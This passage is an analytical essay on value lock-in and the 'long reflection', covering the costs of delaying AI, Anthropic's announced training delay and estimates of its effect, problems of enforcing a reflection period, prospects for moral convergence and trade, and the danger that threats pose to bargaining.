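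Rulers don't need all of this technology at the start. They might secure power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the rulers have a 20% chance of losing power in the first period, and halve the risk in each period after that. Their chance of never losing power is:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

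If a government's risk of losing power stayed at 20% per period, it would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten periods, and it would eventually fall. But if the risk shrinks quickly enough, a government that could fairly easily lose power today might already be on its way to permanent rule.

MacAskill estimates, based on his own judgement, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. The constitution example assumes that the rulers can give an AI a complicated goal exactly as they intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A ruler who only wants to stay in power could give the AI a much simpler goal, so tyranny may be easier to make permanent than a good constitution. Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated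 Earth's civilization would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last forever, though that wouldn't help the people who lived under it.

### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might have saved many of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom and colleagues note that superintelligence might end ageing. People who care a lot about their own survival, or their family's, may therefore reject any plan that is too slow to save them.

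The usual reply is that people can postpone permanent decisions without postponing medicine. By Ord's estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so waiting ten thousand years to settle other galaxies would lose only 0.0002% of it. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, suggests slowing down dangerous uses of AI while speeding up others, such as health and education. This is difficult because the general systems that would help researchers cure diseases would also help them build more powerful AI, which may be what people most need to slow down.

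Even a short delay in AI is hard to achieve. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting pretraining, the first stage of training its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Amodei will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

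But this would delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues during that time and the company can still make most of the progress it would otherwise have made. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that modelling by the AI Futures Project gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

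Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland predicts that continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

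All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that such measures would gain much less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, let alone the centuries Ord has in mind. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Both positions imply that one company can't keep humanity's options open by itself.

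### Who would enforce the wait

Before a long reflection could begin, somebody would have to prevent wars, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI projects. That might require worldwide surveillance or a single dominant power, and either could be impossible to remove afterwards. MacAskill expects leaders to face strong pressure to secure their power during the transition, partly because surveillance would reduce some of the risks, and they could then use it to stay in power.

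Several governments could share the job instead. MacAskill thinks two countries could in principle agree to a treaty that AI would enforce, as long as each could check that the other's military and police AI was built to obey it. The treaty could have an expiry date, like the temporary agreements Forethought recommends. Such a treaty would reduce the danger of one ruler taking over, but inspectors would need to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which they can't yet do reliably. If people must choose a way to enforce safety before inspectors can do this, they may have to make at least one permanent decision without much reflection.

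A rule that keeps options open must also last. If any new government could repeal it, the first one that wanted to claim the galaxy would do so. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. But this means locking in the views that people hold now about which options matter and how to debate them. Germany's constitution similarly forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, which limits what Germans can choose in order to protect their ability to make other choices.

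Making a rule permanent seems reasonable when it excludes far fewer futures than it protects. A ban on permanent dictatorship, for example, closes one path and leaves an enormous number open. However, MacAskill notes that a world that starts by fixing only a few minimal moral norms could drift into fixing much more. Making permanent rules harder to add than to remove could reduce this risk, but it would also make dangerous gaps in the rules harder to fill.

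Hanson doubts that such limited rules would be enough. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that irreversible change is normal. Over a few decades, many small decisions add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo, even if nobody intended them. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required wide agreement, a small group could prolong it forever. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson adds that a world government might decay, destroy civilization or forbid anyone to leave Earth.

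In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter attributes the disagreement to values, saying that Hanson sees little benefit in a project meant to make the future good by today's standards because he doesn't especially want that. This may explain why the long reflection doesn't appeal to him, but it doesn't answer his argument about enforcement, which should worry people who do want to protect today's values.

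A better answer is to restrict only a few decisions, such as claims on other stars or laws that no one can ever repeal, and let the rest of life change. Arel describes an alternative called "ongoing reflection", in which people think carefully before each big step and never have to produce a final answer. But Hanson's gradual changes would continue. If parents chose slightly more obedient children in every generation, people might eventually lose the ability to question their leaders, though no single choice would have looked important enough to restrict.

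Those who run the reflection would also have interests of their own. An official whose job depended on it, for instance, would have a reason to prolong it by finding more questions. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper that defends markets and democracy, argues that people who plan for the far future make too little use of economics, law and public choice theory, which studies politicians and officials as people with ordinary motives. It gives viatopia and the long reflection as examples. According to the paper, these fields tend to make bad futures look less likely and also complicate several of the proposed remedies.

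Finally, Arel points out that the public would have to accept the plan twice, first by agreeing to reflect before making large changes and later by acting on the result. Arel is hopeful because most people are content once they have enough, and AI could give them far more than that. But contented people might not bother to act on a surprising conclusion about distant galaxies.

### Would people choose well?

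In the example with A and B, waiting raised the chance of a correct choice from 60% to 90%. If it raised the chance to only 65%, the expected value would be 68.5 instead of 91, and a 7% risk of catastrophe would be enough to make waiting a mistake. The case for keeping options open therefore depends on how much better people would choose after waiting.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines this question assuming that great futures are a narrow target. People might still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Almost no way of shaping metal produces something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them.

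People might all come to agree about what is good and want to achieve it. They already agree on the value of many things, such as health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people who value them may still have very different ultimate aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare us to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together but could end up very far apart if they each kept going for a hundred miles. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what they want both support better hospitals today. With enough technology, the first might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss in which there is hardly anything left to want.

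Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical mistakes. That might resolve many disputes, but people could still start from different values or refuse the advice. If you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that thousands of years of reflection would lead you to give the money to strangers, you would probably still buy the present.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. The second half of this argument works only if very few kinds of future are nearly the best. If many are, people could disagree about the details and still reach one.

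Wealth might make people more generous, since they can buy only so much comfort for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wishes are also impossible to satisfy. A person might want a thousand more years of bliss, then another thousand, or more galaxies than anyone else.

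Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade. A millionaire who loves coins that show Julius Caesar can buy most of them, because nobody else wants them as much. Similarly, a small group that cares about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so is cheap. Two groups could also divide the galaxies between them, as in *Stratified Utopia*. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups. If one values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

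Trade works less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible but would use them differently. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god seem similar but have little to offer each other. Either might find it easier to bargain with environmentalists. What the best moral view achieves may then depend on how much its supporters own at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 had altruistic wishes of the right kind, such people would make up only about one in 100 of those whose wishes keep growing with their resources.

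Trade also depends on how widely power is shared. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values, and everyone else has nothing to bargain with. Democracy can also block trade, because a majority could ban something it mildly dislikes even if a minority cares about it more than anything else. Forethought therefore considers it important in itself how people make collective decisions, which supports MacAskill's emphasis on process in viatopia.

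MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of what it could. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the case for trade and agreement, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

### How threats could spoil a bargain

The same freedom to bargain lets people make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating a vast number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses, and would have been better off if Alice had never existed. The people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

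If people do carry out threats, a small number could be enough to ruin the future. Suppose that people use 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and that a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If each 1% used well is worth 1, the good adds up to 99 and the harm to 100, so the future is worse than nothing. Harm might outweigh good because suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness, or because it matters more.

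A legal system could forbid such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last, since anyone who expected to gain from making threats would have a reason to oppose it. They admit they haven't studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about these threats can make people more likely to use them. They still think preventing threats justifies large sacrifices. People who want to keep good futures open may therefore have to agree early to a permanent ban on this one kind of bargaining.
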